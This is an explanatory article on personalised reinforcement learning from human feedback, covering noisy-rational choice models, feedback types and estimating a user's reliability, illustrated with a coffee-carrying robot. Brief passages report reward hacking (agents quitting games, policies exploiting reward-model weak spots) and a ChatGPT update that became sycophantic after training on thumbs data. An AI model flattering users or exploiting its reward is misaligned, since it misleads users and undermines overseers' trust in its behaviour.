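# Personalised reinforcement learning from human feedback: choosing feedback types and judging how far to trust individual users

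## How a system learns a reward from one person's feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a program when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. A designer has to write the rule that sets the reward. This is easy for a video game with a score but hard for almost any task in a home, and a badly chosen rule rewards behaviour nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early because staying in it cost them points. In RLHF, a person judges samples of behaviour, a model is fitted to those judgments, and the program trains on the rewards that model gives instead of on a hand-written rule.

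Suppose the owner of a home robot wants it to carry a mug of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it. Robot researchers often use versions of this scene. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that carries a cup over a laptop until a person steps in to correct it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) begin with a person who shows a robot how to carry the cup, but focuses so much on keeping it upright that her distance from the laptop varies between tries.

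The owner wants the mug upright and well clear of the laptop, and she wants her coffee soon. Her *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves what she wants, including how she trades these goals against one another. The robot cannot access this function directly, so it learns an estimate of it, called a *reward model*. In robot learning, the reward model is often a weighted sum. The system describes a path by its features (tilt of the mug, distance from the laptop, time taken), multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds the results. It can then learn what the owner wants by learning a few weights. Larger systems use a neural network instead.

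### Judging, fitting, training

The modern pipeline goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts according to its *policy*, the rule by which it picks its next action, and the policy is adjusted to raise the predicted reward. In the second, the system takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the third, the system adjusts a reward model so that its scores predict the person's choices as closely as possible, and the policy trains on the new scores.

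Christiano and colleagues tried this on Atari games and simulated robots, with paid contractors as the judges. The contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair, and each experiment used between half an hour and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of what the agents did. A reward model is needed because agents of this kind require hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than a person can score. The judging continued during training, and the fresh comparisons stopped the policy from exploiting weak spots in the reward model.

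These were real people, each judging a task that someone else had described in a sentence or two. The experiments show that the method can handle human answers, but they give little evidence about whether it can learn what one particular person wants.

In the mug case, the robot shows its owner two clips. In clip A the arm swings wide around the laptop, and in clip B it cuts straight across the keyboard. She picks A, so the system increases the weight on distance from the laptop, and the robot practises until its paths score well under the new weights. Then it shows her clips of the improved paths.

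A chat assistant goes through the same steps with text, with the user's prompt in place of the scene on the table and the answer in place of the path. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual order in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people, then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's own answers, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In their example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. To make the reward model, developers typically take a trained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number.

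The last step, training the policy, includes a brake. The assistant's policy maximises

expected reward − τ × (distance from the reference model)

where the reference model is usually the fine-tuned model from the first step, the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and τ sets how hard the brake bites. Without it, a policy under strong pressure drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates.

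### How much an answer is worth

People's answers do not follow their wishes perfectly. The owner may misjudge a distance on a small screen, or tap the wrong clip. Most work in the field handles this with the *noisy-rational model*, also called the Boltzmann model, under which people choose better options more often but not always. For a comparison between A and B it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

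Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β is the *rationality coefficient*, which sets how reliably choices follow the reward. With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952.

Suppose the wide path is worth exactly 1 more to the owner than the short one. At β = 0 she picks at random. She picks the wide path with probability 0.62 at β = 0.5, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.95 at β = 3. Her preference is the same throughout, but her choice contradicts it nearly four times in ten at β = 0.5 and one time in twenty at β = 3.

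The system can use the formula in reverse to infer what a person values from her answers. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely guesses, that the owner values the wide path over the short one by 1, or that she values the short path over the wide one by 1. If she picks the wide path, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first guess from 50% to 62% if her β is 0.5, and to 95% if her β is 3. Each answer shifts the logarithm of the odds by β, so six agreeing answers at β = 0.5 carry the same weight as one answer at β = 3. A wrong value of β therefore makes the system give answers the wrong weight. If it assumes 3 for a person whose real value is 0.5, it becomes 95% confident after one answer but favours the wrong guess 38% of the time.

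β and the reward difference appear in the formula only as a product, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust an owner. An owner with β = 3 and a mild preference worth 1 gives the same pattern of answers as an owner with β = 1 and a strong preference worth 3. More comparisons of the same pair will never separate the two, so the system needs outside information to determine β, such as answers to questions whose right answer is already known. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the pattern of answers unchanged because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

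One justification for this formula is that it follows exactly if a person perceives each option's value with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and picks whichever option looks best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it another way, as the description that assumes the least about someone whose choices are, on average, within some slack of the best. More slack means a lower β. The formula is also easy to compute and differentiate.

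The formula is not quite right even as a model of carelessness, because it makes the chance of a mistake approach zero as the gap between two options grows, whereas a person can tap the wrong clip however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, with either option equally likely. In the mug example, this lowers the owner's probability at β = 3 from 0.95 to about 0.91 and caps it at 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

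Consistent errors are more worrying than random ones. If someone always underestimates how close the mug came to the laptop, random noise does not describe their errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the noisy-rational model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot be used to infer the right reward from their behaviour. The paper proposes a replacement that allows for systematically poor choices, but it tests this model only on predicting people and cooperating with them, and leaves reward learning to later work.

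### Feedback as a choice

Besides comparing clips, the owner guides the arm by hand, hits the stop button, or says "not over the laptop". Jeon and colleagues found a common form for all of these, which they call reward-rational choice. Each piece of feedback is a choice from a *choice set*, the options the person could have chosen, and a *grounding function* maps each option to robot behaviour. Grounding is necessary because rewards are assigned to behaviour, such as the path that results from a button press, and not to the press itself.

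With these two ingredients the noisy-rational model extends to any number of options. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(path of c)) / sum over all options of exp(β · r(path of that option))

where "path of c" is whatever behaviour the grounding function assigns to c. (An option may also stand for several possible paths, and then the average reward goes into the formula.)

For a comparison, the choice set is the two clips on the screen, the grounding maps each clip to itself, and the general formula reduces to the one above.

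To give a demonstration, the owner guides the arm along one path without being shown any options. The system treats every other path she could have traced as an option she turned down. If there were only four possible paths, worth 2, 1, 0 and 0, she would trace the best one with probability 0.61 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. A real arm has far more possible paths, so practical methods have to approximate the sum over them.

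A robot can learn about its owner's reward from an emergency stop, even though the signal is a single button press. The owner chooses between pressing and not pressing. Not pressing corresponds to the path the robot was about to complete, and pressing corresponds to the path up to that moment, followed by standing still until the time runs out. If coffee on the keyboard is worth −3 to the owner and a mug held in mid-air is worth −1, she presses with probability 0.88 at β = 1. From the press, the robot can infer that the rest of its planned path was worse than not delivering the coffee, so it can avoid similar paths in future as well as stopping now.

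The stop button also shows a weakness in the approach. If not pressing it is a choice, then every path the robot completes counts as mild approval, including those it completed while the owner was in the next room. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the system has to guess an unseen choice set and may guess wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues report that, in work by Freedman and others, some wrong guesses about the choice set changed performance drastically and others did no harm.

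Reward-rational choice is a formalism illustrated on small simulated grid worlds, and it provides no evidence that people really choose this way. It is useful because, once each type of feedback has a choice set and a grounding, the system can multiply the probabilities together and learn from both a demonstration and a stop, with a separate β for each type. It also suggests interpretations of feedback that are easy to miss. People tend to praise or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. A thumbs-down in a chat window plausibly works the same way, as a choice of the answer the user had hoped for over the one they got.

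### What the standard method assumes about people

The standard method assumes that the people giving feedback share one reward function, have the same fixed β, and all use one feedback type. In their position paper *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that such models are too simple because feedback depends on the person and the situation and changes during the interaction. They report no experiments, but it is easy to see how each assumption fails.

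Most language-model pipelines fit a single reward model to everybody's comparisons. If half the users like terse answers and half like long ones, equally strongly, the best single fit gives both lengths the same reward, and the assistant learns that length does not matter to anyone. A *personalised reward model* has a part fitted to the individual user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that each user supplies only a few comparisons, so a separate model per person overfits, and proposes learning a common starting point that adapts quickly to each user. Most personalised models instead feed the user's past comparisons to the model along with the new question. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models given comparisons this way fail to capture which answer the user preferred, and they adjust a small set of user-specific weights instead. *Personalized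 RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models against individual users' profiles and criteria, reports a significant gap in personalisation even among the best models.

Plain Bradley–Terry fitting implicitly sets β to 1 for everyone. Each user could have her own β, but a single value per person may still be too coarse. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature of the task, on the grounds that a person demonstrating a movement cannot attend to everything at once. In the mug example, if the owner's demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances, two explanations fit equally well: she may not care about the laptop (a weight near zero), or she may care but have been concentrating on the mug (a β near zero for the laptop feature). Bobu and colleagues read a low β as a sign that the robot's list of features is missing whatever the person was trying to correct, so their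 robot asks her to teach it a new feature.

Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons. In robot learning, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) fits one reward model to demonstrations, corrections and preferences, in whatever order the person gives them. Chat systems also collect several types of feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, free-form comments, and guesses at satisfaction based on the wording or length of a user's next message. Adding feedback types does not necessarily improve the reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs data as a reward signal, and the company's early assessment was that this, combined with other changes, may have helped make the model too eager to please.

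Dropping all three assumptions at once is harder than dropping any one of them, because each dropped assumption adds quantities to estimate from the same limited amount of feedback the owner is willing to give. Lindner and El-Assady concede that more realistic models of people will probably make learning harder.

### What to ask, how far to believe it, what to say

A system that learns from one person must make decisions that the standard pipeline fixes in advance. Lindner and El-Assady pose these as open research questions: how to choose the type of feedback for an individual user, how much to trust that user's responses, and which explanations would help the user give better feedback.

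After a single demonstration that passed close to the laptop, the robot has to decide whether to ask for another demonstration, ask for a comparison between a wide path and a short one, or ask for nothing and wait for the owner to correct it. These types of feedback carry different information and take different amounts of effort from her. When she answers, the robot has to decide how far to trust her. As the arithmetic above shows, one choice between two clips can justify 62% confidence or 95%, depending on how reliable she is assumed to be. The robot also has to decide what to tell her before she answers. Merker and colleagues have their robot name the feature in question, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and then ask for a new demonstration.

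These choices affect each other. A sentence about the laptop may make the owner's next demonstration more reliable on that feature, in which case the robot should use a higher β for it. A demonstration can then be worth requesting where a comparison would otherwise have been better.

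## What each type of feedback tells the system and asks of the user

The robot's choice between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison should depend on what it would learn from each and how much work each would be for the owner. The table describes seven feedback types for the coffee-carrying robot. The last column assumes that the owner makes no mistakes.

| Feedback type | What the owner does | What the robot can infer |
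|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores one path 7 out of 10 | The path's reward, on her own scale |
| Comparison | Picks the wide path over the short one | The wide path has the higher reward |
| Scale feedback | Moves a slider most of the way towards the wide path | The wide path is better, and by how much |
| Correction | Pushes the arm away from the laptop as it moves | The changed path beats the planned one |
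| Demonstration | Guides the arm through the whole task | Her path is at least as good as any other she could have traced |
| Description of a feature | States that paths over the laptop are bad | Every path with that feature loses reward |
| Free language | Remarks "that was too close for me" | Whatever the system can make of the words |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and reduces their many criteria for good feedback to seven qualities. Two concern the user. Feedback is expressive if it lets her convey what she means, and easy if it takes little time and thought. Two concern the interface. Feedback is definite if it is clear exactly what the system measured and how sure the user was, and context-independent if the same answer would mean the same thing in another situation. The other three matter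 for learning. Feedback is precise if the user would give the same answer again, unbiased if her errors do not consistently go in one direction, and informative if it changes the reward model a lot.

These qualities trade off against each other. An owner choosing between two clips has little room to be inconsistent, but also little room to express herself. The framework is conceptual, so Metz and colleagues' rankings of feedback types by these qualities are expectations based on the literature and reasoning, and experiments may not confirm them.

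### Ratings, comparisons and sliders

A rating places one path on a scale, so the robot can compare it with every other path the owner has rated. Ten ratings order or tie 45 pairs of paths. But the owner has to keep the scale in her head. The meaning of a 7 depends on what she saw just before, and it may drift as the robot improves and she expects more. Metz and colleagues also report a known tendency for people to give more positive than negative ratings.

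A thumbs-up in a chat window is a rating on a very short scale, and users usually give it without being asked. Those who do probably had a strong reaction, as Metz and colleagues point out, so an unprompted rating should count differently from a requested one.

A user comparing two options doesn't have to remember a rating scale, because both options are in front of her. Metz and colleagues therefore expect comparisons and rankings to be the most consistent type of feedback. But each comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a ten-point rating can provide up to 3.3 bits. The owner has to watch two clips to provide that one bit, and if she finds them nearly equal, her answer provides almost no information.

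Scale feedback is meant to get more information from the same two clips by having the owner show how much better one is. She moves a slider towards the clip she prefers, and the stronger her preference, the further she moves it. Suppose the robot's estimates already show that she prefers the wide path, but give equal probability to it being worth 1 more to her or 3 more. If she simply picks the wide path, then at β = 1 the probability of the larger gap rises from 50% to just 57%, because she would probably have picked that path in either case. If she uses a slider that shows the true gap plus a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 3 raises that probability from 50% to 88%.

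This gain depends on the owner using the slider as the robot assumes. If the true gap is 3 but she moves every slider half as far as the robot expects, the robot infers a gap of 1.5 and becomes 73% confident in the wrong answer. The slider replaces the ambiguity between a strong preference and a reliable chooser with one between a weak preference and a cautious user. The robot again needs outside information to resolve it.

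### Corrections, demonstrations and words

To correct the robot, the user has to be watching, notice the problem in time and know of a better path. The correction shows the robot where on the path the problem was. Metz and colleagues expect corrections to be more consistent than demonstrations, because the user starts from a path she can see. The typical problem is that a push changes more than she intended. If pushing the arm away from the laptop also tips the mug, a robot that treats the whole changed path as her choice will infer that she does not mind the tilt.

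A perfect demonstration would be the most informative answer in the table, since it shows that one path is at least as good as every alternative. It also takes the most work, and the owner has to be able to do the task herself. Metz and colleagues expect her demonstrations to vary a good deal between tries, because she picks from a vast set of paths without having them laid out for her. Her limits also affect the data. If her arm shakes, the demonstrated path shakes too, and the robot may learn that she prefers a shaky path. A chat user demonstrates by writing the answer she wanted, so she has to know that answer already.

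Describing a feature can replace many comparisons, since a rule such as "never over the laptop" also applies to paths the robot has not yet tried. This type of feedback fails if the robot has no feature for what the user describes, or if the rule has exceptions she did not think of. For example, she may not mind the robot passing over the laptop once it is closed.

Free language is the easiest feedback for most users to give and lets them express the most, but the system has to work out what they meant. The simplest method that Metz and colleagues mention is a sentiment classifier, which turns a remark into −1, 0 or +1. It would reduce "That was too close for me" to −1, losing the user's point about distance. A language model can keep that content but can also misread it, and the owner will not find out until the robot does something odd. Phrasing also differs more between people than scores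 or comparisons do.

Verbal feedback can give the system information about the user as well as about the reward. In one example from Metz and colleagues, a user mentions that her eyesight is poor and that she may confuse small objects. This is a good reason to trust her less when a comparison depends on a small object, though it gives no information about what she wants from the robot.

### Six types with simulated users

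The expectations above come from argument, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six feedback types in the same experiment: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, descriptions, and descriptive preferences, in which the user compares two kinds of situation instead of two clips. A program, rather than people, generated all the feedback, using each task's true reward or agents already trained to do the task well.

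In six of the ten tasks, a simulated body learns to move (Half-Cheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid, all standard tests in reinforcement learning). The others are a sweeping task for a robot arm and three driving tasks (merging, motorway driving and a roundabout).

The program made the feedback as follows:

- For ratings, it divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and scored each clip, of up to 50 steps, from 1 to 10.
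- For comparisons, it picked the clip with the higher total reward, after discarding pairs that were nearly tied.
- For corrections, it returned the simulation to the start of a clip, let several expert agents try from there, and kept the best attempt if it beat the original.
- For demonstrations, it used the same expert attempts on their own. The reward model learned to score them above random behaviour.
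- For descriptions, it sorted individual moments (a situation plus an action) into 10,000 clusters of similar moments and reported the average reward in each. For descriptive preferences, it compared pairs of clusters.

Metz and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each type of feedback, using 10,000 clips or clusters, and trained new agents with these models. They repeated this with five different sets of feedback.

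To imitate human error, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the underlying rewards and derived the answers from the altered values. A noisy rating moves up or down the scale. A noisy comparison flips only if the error reverses the order of the two clips, which happens mostly when their rewards are close. For demonstrations, they added noise directly to the recorded states and actions. One number sets the amount of noise for all feedback types. The paper confusingly calls it β, although here a larger value means a less reliable user. This noise does not include personal habits such as always rating high, and Metz and colleagues concede that it may understate human error, since real people also misclick on easy pairs.

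With error-free feedback, agents trained on some feedback types performed as well as the expert agents in three of the tasks. In other tasks, including Swimmer and Ant, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best in Swimmer. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, even though the field uses comparisons by default.

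Descriptions were also the most robust to noise, with a heavy loss on only one of the six movement tasks, Swimmer. The reward models fitted to ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward as noise increased. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise scrambles the labels on near-identical pairs, so the model learns more from the clear differences.

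Results from simulated descriptions don't justify having a system ask its user for descriptions. A simulated description is the average true reward of a cluster of joint positions and motor commands. No owner could report such a number, and collecting 10,000 of them comes close to reading the reward function directly. "Never over the laptop" is also a description, but a far vaguer one. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from real people is difficult.

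The quantity of feedback matters just as much for a system that serves one person. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, so 10,000 comparisons would take one person between 8 and 14 hours. When Metz and colleagues cut the amount of feedback, all types performed worse, but the decline was relatively small for comparisons and noticeable for ratings and descriptions. The method may explain part of that decline, because they computed the rating bands and the clusters on the full data before cutting it. Even so, the ranking of feedback types at 10,000 answers may not hold for a user who gives fifty.

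The experiment also undermines the common practice of judging feedback by how closely the learned reward matches the true one. Agents performed poorly in Ant, where the match was close, and came near expert level in Humanoid, where it was weaker, especially for demonstrations. A reward model can be wrong about most situations and still guide an agent well if it is right where the agent's decisions depend on it.

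Combining the types helped only sometimes. Metz and colleagues put the outputs of the six reward models on a common scale and averaged them, and in a second version gave more weight to whichever model was more certain about a given moment. Averaging is cruder than multiplying the probabilities of all the answers within one model, as the reward-rational formula allows. The combination equalled the best single type in Half-Cheetah, but in Walker2d it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

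A smaller preliminary experiment on Half-Cheetah suggests why. Corrections were the weakest feedback type in that set-up. Every pair without them did better than either of its types alone, and sets of three did considerably better without them. Averaging lets the weakest type affect the result, so a system with several feedback types still has to work out which to rely on. For a real user, that may depend on the person as well as the task.

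### What the effort looks like with real users

Simulated users do not get tired, so the experiment could not measure how much effort any of this takes. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured that effort in people for whom it is unusually high. They recruited ten adults whose arm use was limited by partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and ALS, a progressive disease of the motor nerves. The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot fetching objects in a kitchen and setting them down near the user, then gave their preferences for how fast it should move, how often it should notify them, and how much distance it should keep.

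Every participant used three methods, in varied order:

| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparisons | Chose between pairs of robot configurations | Stopped at 30 min, with about 41 of 153 pairs done |
| Free language | Commented on each phase of the task by speech or text | 6 min 16 s |

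The comparisons took about 44 seconds each, roughly ten times as long as the contractors needed for their short clips. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Shankar and colleagues used so many comparisons because they did not want to assume that preferences for separate features can simply be added together. In their example, someone may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but still dislike a fast, silent robot because it startles them. A reward model that adds up separate weights for speed and silence would rate that robot highest.

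Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard measure with six scales, including mental demand and frustration. They reported a lower burden for free language than for comparisons on all six. Compared with the questionnaire, free language did better on mental demand, physical demand and participants' sense of how well they had done, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse ratings to one participant who was exhausted after going straight from the comparisons to the free-language task. Without this participant, free language did better on both.

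Although the study had only ten participants, the gap between six minutes and an unfinished half hour is large enough to show that exhaustive comparison is impractical for users like these. The sample is too small to rank free language against the questionnaire, because removing one person reverses two of the six results. The study also doesn't rule out comparisons in general, since a system that chooses its pairs well needs fewer of them, but Shankar and colleagues believe that even this would demand too much of their participants.

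A language model first sorted each of the users' comments into categories that occupational therapists use, then wrote out default settings with exceptions and a justification for each, and turned these into yes-or-no decision trees for the robot. The intermediate steps were necessary because translating comments directly into rules had produced severe logical errors in pilot tests. Three occupational therapists judged the resulting rules to be safe and faithful to what the participants had asked for, and the participants largely approved of the settings. But Shankar and colleagues did not compare these rules with ones learned from the questionnaire or the comparisons. The study therefore shows that talking was easier than comparing, but not that it taught the robot more. It also included only people who could speak or type, and someone whose speech the software cannot recognise may find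 free language the hardest of the three.

### Adding a reason to an answer

One comment in that study, "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe", contains a reason as well as a complaint. Users can attach reasons to narrower types of feedback too. Reasons could add the most to comparisons, which don't show why the user preferred one option.

Suppose that every wide path in the robot's clips is also slow, and the owner keeps choosing these paths because of the laptop. She would make the same choices if she simply preferred slow paths, so even a thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. If she adds "because of the laptop", and people name their real reason four times in five, the probability of the right explanation rises from 50% to 80%. A pair of clips in which the wide path is faster would also help to distinguish the two explanations.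 A reason is worth asking for if giving it takes her less effort than the extra comparisons it replaces.

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, measured something close to this trade-off in video games. In their method, called EXPAND, a person watches a replay of the agent's play, presses one key for a good action and another for a bad one, and marks the parts of the screen that mattered, such as the cars ahead. The system makes five copies of each judged image, blurring everything outside the marked regions to different degrees, and trains the agent to value its actions in the copies as it does in the original. An agent that relied on the scenery would value its actions differently in the blurred copies, and the training corrects this. An object detector proposes regions and tracks them from frame to frame, so the person mostly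 deselects the irrelevant ones.

Three graduate students tried this on Enduro, a car-racing game. In 30 minutes they gave on average 2,405 plain judgments, or 2,026 when they also marked regions. Marking therefore reduced the number of judgments by 16%, so each marked judgment had to be about 1.19 times as useful as a plain one to make up the difference. Marked judgments evidently were more useful than that, because agents trained on them did clearly better with the same 30 minutes of feedback.

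Most of the other evidence for EXPAND comes from a simulated trainer. In those tests, agents in Pong and a simple taxi game needed 35% less feedback to reach near-optimal play, which would make an explained answer worth about one and a half plain ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult game, explanations did no better than plain judgments. Guan and colleagues also found that blurring alone could not account for the gains, because blurring or cropping the images without regard to the marked regions did not help and in some games worsened performance.

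Giving reasons took little effort in Enduro largely because of the setting. Software can easily detect cars and lanes, and the students could judge the replay as it played. The interface also applied each judgment to nearly two seconds of preceding frames. The test shows that real people can give reasons with little effort, but it does not show whether reasons help a system learn what a particular person wants, because the agents also learned from the game's score and good driving in Enduro is not a matter of taste.

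Users can also give reasons that identify a moment instead of a place. A comparison normally applies to the whole clip, so if the mug passes over the keyboard for five steps out of fifty, the robot has to infer which steps made the user reject the clip. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets the user add an explanation to each preference at the level of single steps. Karalus reports faster learning, but with a simulated human supplying the explanations. A program that knows the true reward can easily identify the decisive step, whereas a person may mark the end of the clip because they remember it best.

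With a counterfactual reason, the user tells the system what would have been right. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) extends TAMER, a method in which a person rates an agent's actions as it acts. With a negative rating, the user can name either an action that would have been better in the same situation or a situation in which the same action would have been good. The owner could reject a straight path across the table and add that it would be fine if the laptop were not there. The system then makes two updates from one answer, and learns from the second that the laptop was the problem. The user is adding a correction or a description to a rating, and must be able to imagine an alternative, as with those types of feedback.

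With language models, users can most naturally give a reason by writing a rationale. In the PRISM example, the user's choice of the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa could reflect a preference for correct facts, cautious advice or longer answers. If the user writes "the other one is out of date", a preference for correct facts becomes much more likely. A developer could apply the rationale as a rule when scoring other answers, or train the reward model to predict both the choice and the rationale, so that it has to take into account what the user paid attention to.

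A rationale can mislead the system when the user is wrong about her own reasons. Someone who was won over by length or a confident tone may sincerely write that the answer was more accurate, and a system that relies on the written reason over the pattern of her choices will then learn the wrong thing with more confidence than before. Rationales also take time to type. At 40 words a minute, a fifteen-word reason takes more than 20 seconds, and Christiano and colleagues' contractors could have judged at least four more pairs of clips in that time. The extra 20 seconds matter less for a chat user who has just spent two minutes reading a pair of long answers, because reading another pair would take her much longer.

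## Estimating how noisy one user is

Whatever type of feedback the robot asks for, it needs the owner's β to decide how much each answer should count. It cannot tell from her comparisons alone whether she is careless or has weak preferences, because tripling every weight in the reward function and dividing β by three leaves the predicted answers exactly the same.

The robot does not need to separate β from the weights if one person gives one type of feedback and the robot only has to find the best path. It can learn their product, because tripling every reward leaves the best path unchanged. The robot needs β itself when it combines comparisons with demonstrations, or the owner's answers with someone else's, because it then has to weigh one source against another. A chat assistant can need β even with a single source. Its training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from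 the reference model, and tripling the reward has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third. If two users have the same tastes but one has three times the β, a system that leaves β mixed into the reward will move the more consistent user's assistant further from the reference model.

### What fixes the scale

Tasks with known rewards break the tie. If the system knows how much better one option is, it can calculate β from how often the user picks it:

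β = ln(P / (1 − P)) / (reward difference)

where P is the probability that she picks the better option. If two clips differ by 1 and she picks the better one 73% of the time, her β is 1. It is not enough to know which clip is better, because the formula also needs the size of the difference.

If several people share a reward function, the system can compare their β values without knowing the rewards. Suppose the owner picks the wide path over the short one 73% of the time, and her partner picks it 62% of the time. If both want the same thing, her β is twice his, whatever the wide path is worth. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) proves this for people who judge the same pair, and tests it on two simulated teachers (people who give feedback) with β values of 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 steps of random actions and questions, the mean squared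 error of the estimates was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a nearly random teacher from a fairly reliable one, but not to make finer distinctions.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) extends the idea to crowdworkers who compare many different items. It estimates the items' rewards and each worker's β together, and adds a rule that fixes the overall scale. Its β runs from −1 to 1, with negative values describing workers who tend to pick the worse option. The workers need not all judge the same pair, but their comparisons must link the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that without such links, comparisons can't show how two items' rewards relate.

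Assuming that users share a reward function is a strong assumption. If the partner cares half as much about the laptop, his answers look the same as they would if he were half as reliable. Freedman and colleagues point out that several well-known language-model projects treated all feedback as coming from one teacher, although their annotators and researchers disagreed with each other 23% to 37% of the time.

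A third solution is to fix the scale by convention. Suppose the robot's reward has two weights, for distance and tilt, and the designer requires their squares to add up to 1. If the owner's comparisons give products of β and each weight of 1.8 and 2.4, the only possible split is a β of 3 with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A person with products of 0.3 and 0.4 has the same weights but a β of 0.5. This needs no calibration, but it assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Someone who hardly minds what the robot does will get a low β however carefully she answers.

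Money can also serve as the scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first learns the product of β and a person's costs from comparisons, then asks about options that come with different payments. In the mug example, suppose the owner picks the wide path 73% of the time, and the robot then offers her a dollar to accept the short one. If she still picks the wide path 62% of the time, her β is 0.5 per dollar and the wide path is worth $2 to her. If she picks it only 12% of the time, her β is 3 per dollar and the wide path is worth about 33 cents. This method assumes that a dollar means the same to everyone, so a rich owner who barely notices the dollar will look unreliable.

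### Calibration on known rewards

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied calibration with simulated users moving through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares. A reward function gives each of four colours a value, and a path earns the value of every square it lands on. During calibration, the system tells the user what each colour is worth and asks for feedback as if those values were the user's own. It collects five answers for each of four randomly chosen reward functions.

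Because the system knows the rewards, β is the only unknown. It picks the β that makes the recorded answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For comparisons, this means finding the β that maximises

sum over answers of ln(1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)))

where the gap is the reward of the chosen path minus the reward of the rejected one. The system repeats this for each feedback type, since a person may be good at comparing paths and bad at demonstrating them.

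If all twenty pairs differ by 1 and the user gets 15 right, the estimate is ln(15/5), or 1.1. But a user whose true β is 1 could easily get 13 or 17 right, giving estimates of 0.62 or 1.73. A perfect score is worse because it makes the estimate infinite, and the system would then treat the user as incapable of error. A user with a β of 3 has a 38% chance of getting all twenty right. A designer can prevent infinite estimates by capping β, or by starting from a reasonable guess and using the twenty answers only to adjust it.

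A calibration pair is of little use if it is so easy that nearly everyone gets it right or so hard that everyone guesses. The most informative pairs are those the user gets right about 92% of the time. Even with these pairs, 20 comparisons leave a standard error of about a third of β, and reducing it to a fifth of β takes nearly 60 comparisons. Making that many would take three to five minutes at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, but about 40 minutes at the pace of the participants with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study.

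Ghosal and colleagues report much smaller average errors, between 0.05 and 0.06 for each of the three feedback types they tested (demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops). A demonstration contains many moves, so twenty demonstrations hold far more information than twenty comparisons. An error of 0.06 for comparisons is hard to explain at β = 1. The average may include users with very low β, or positive and negative errors that cancel out.

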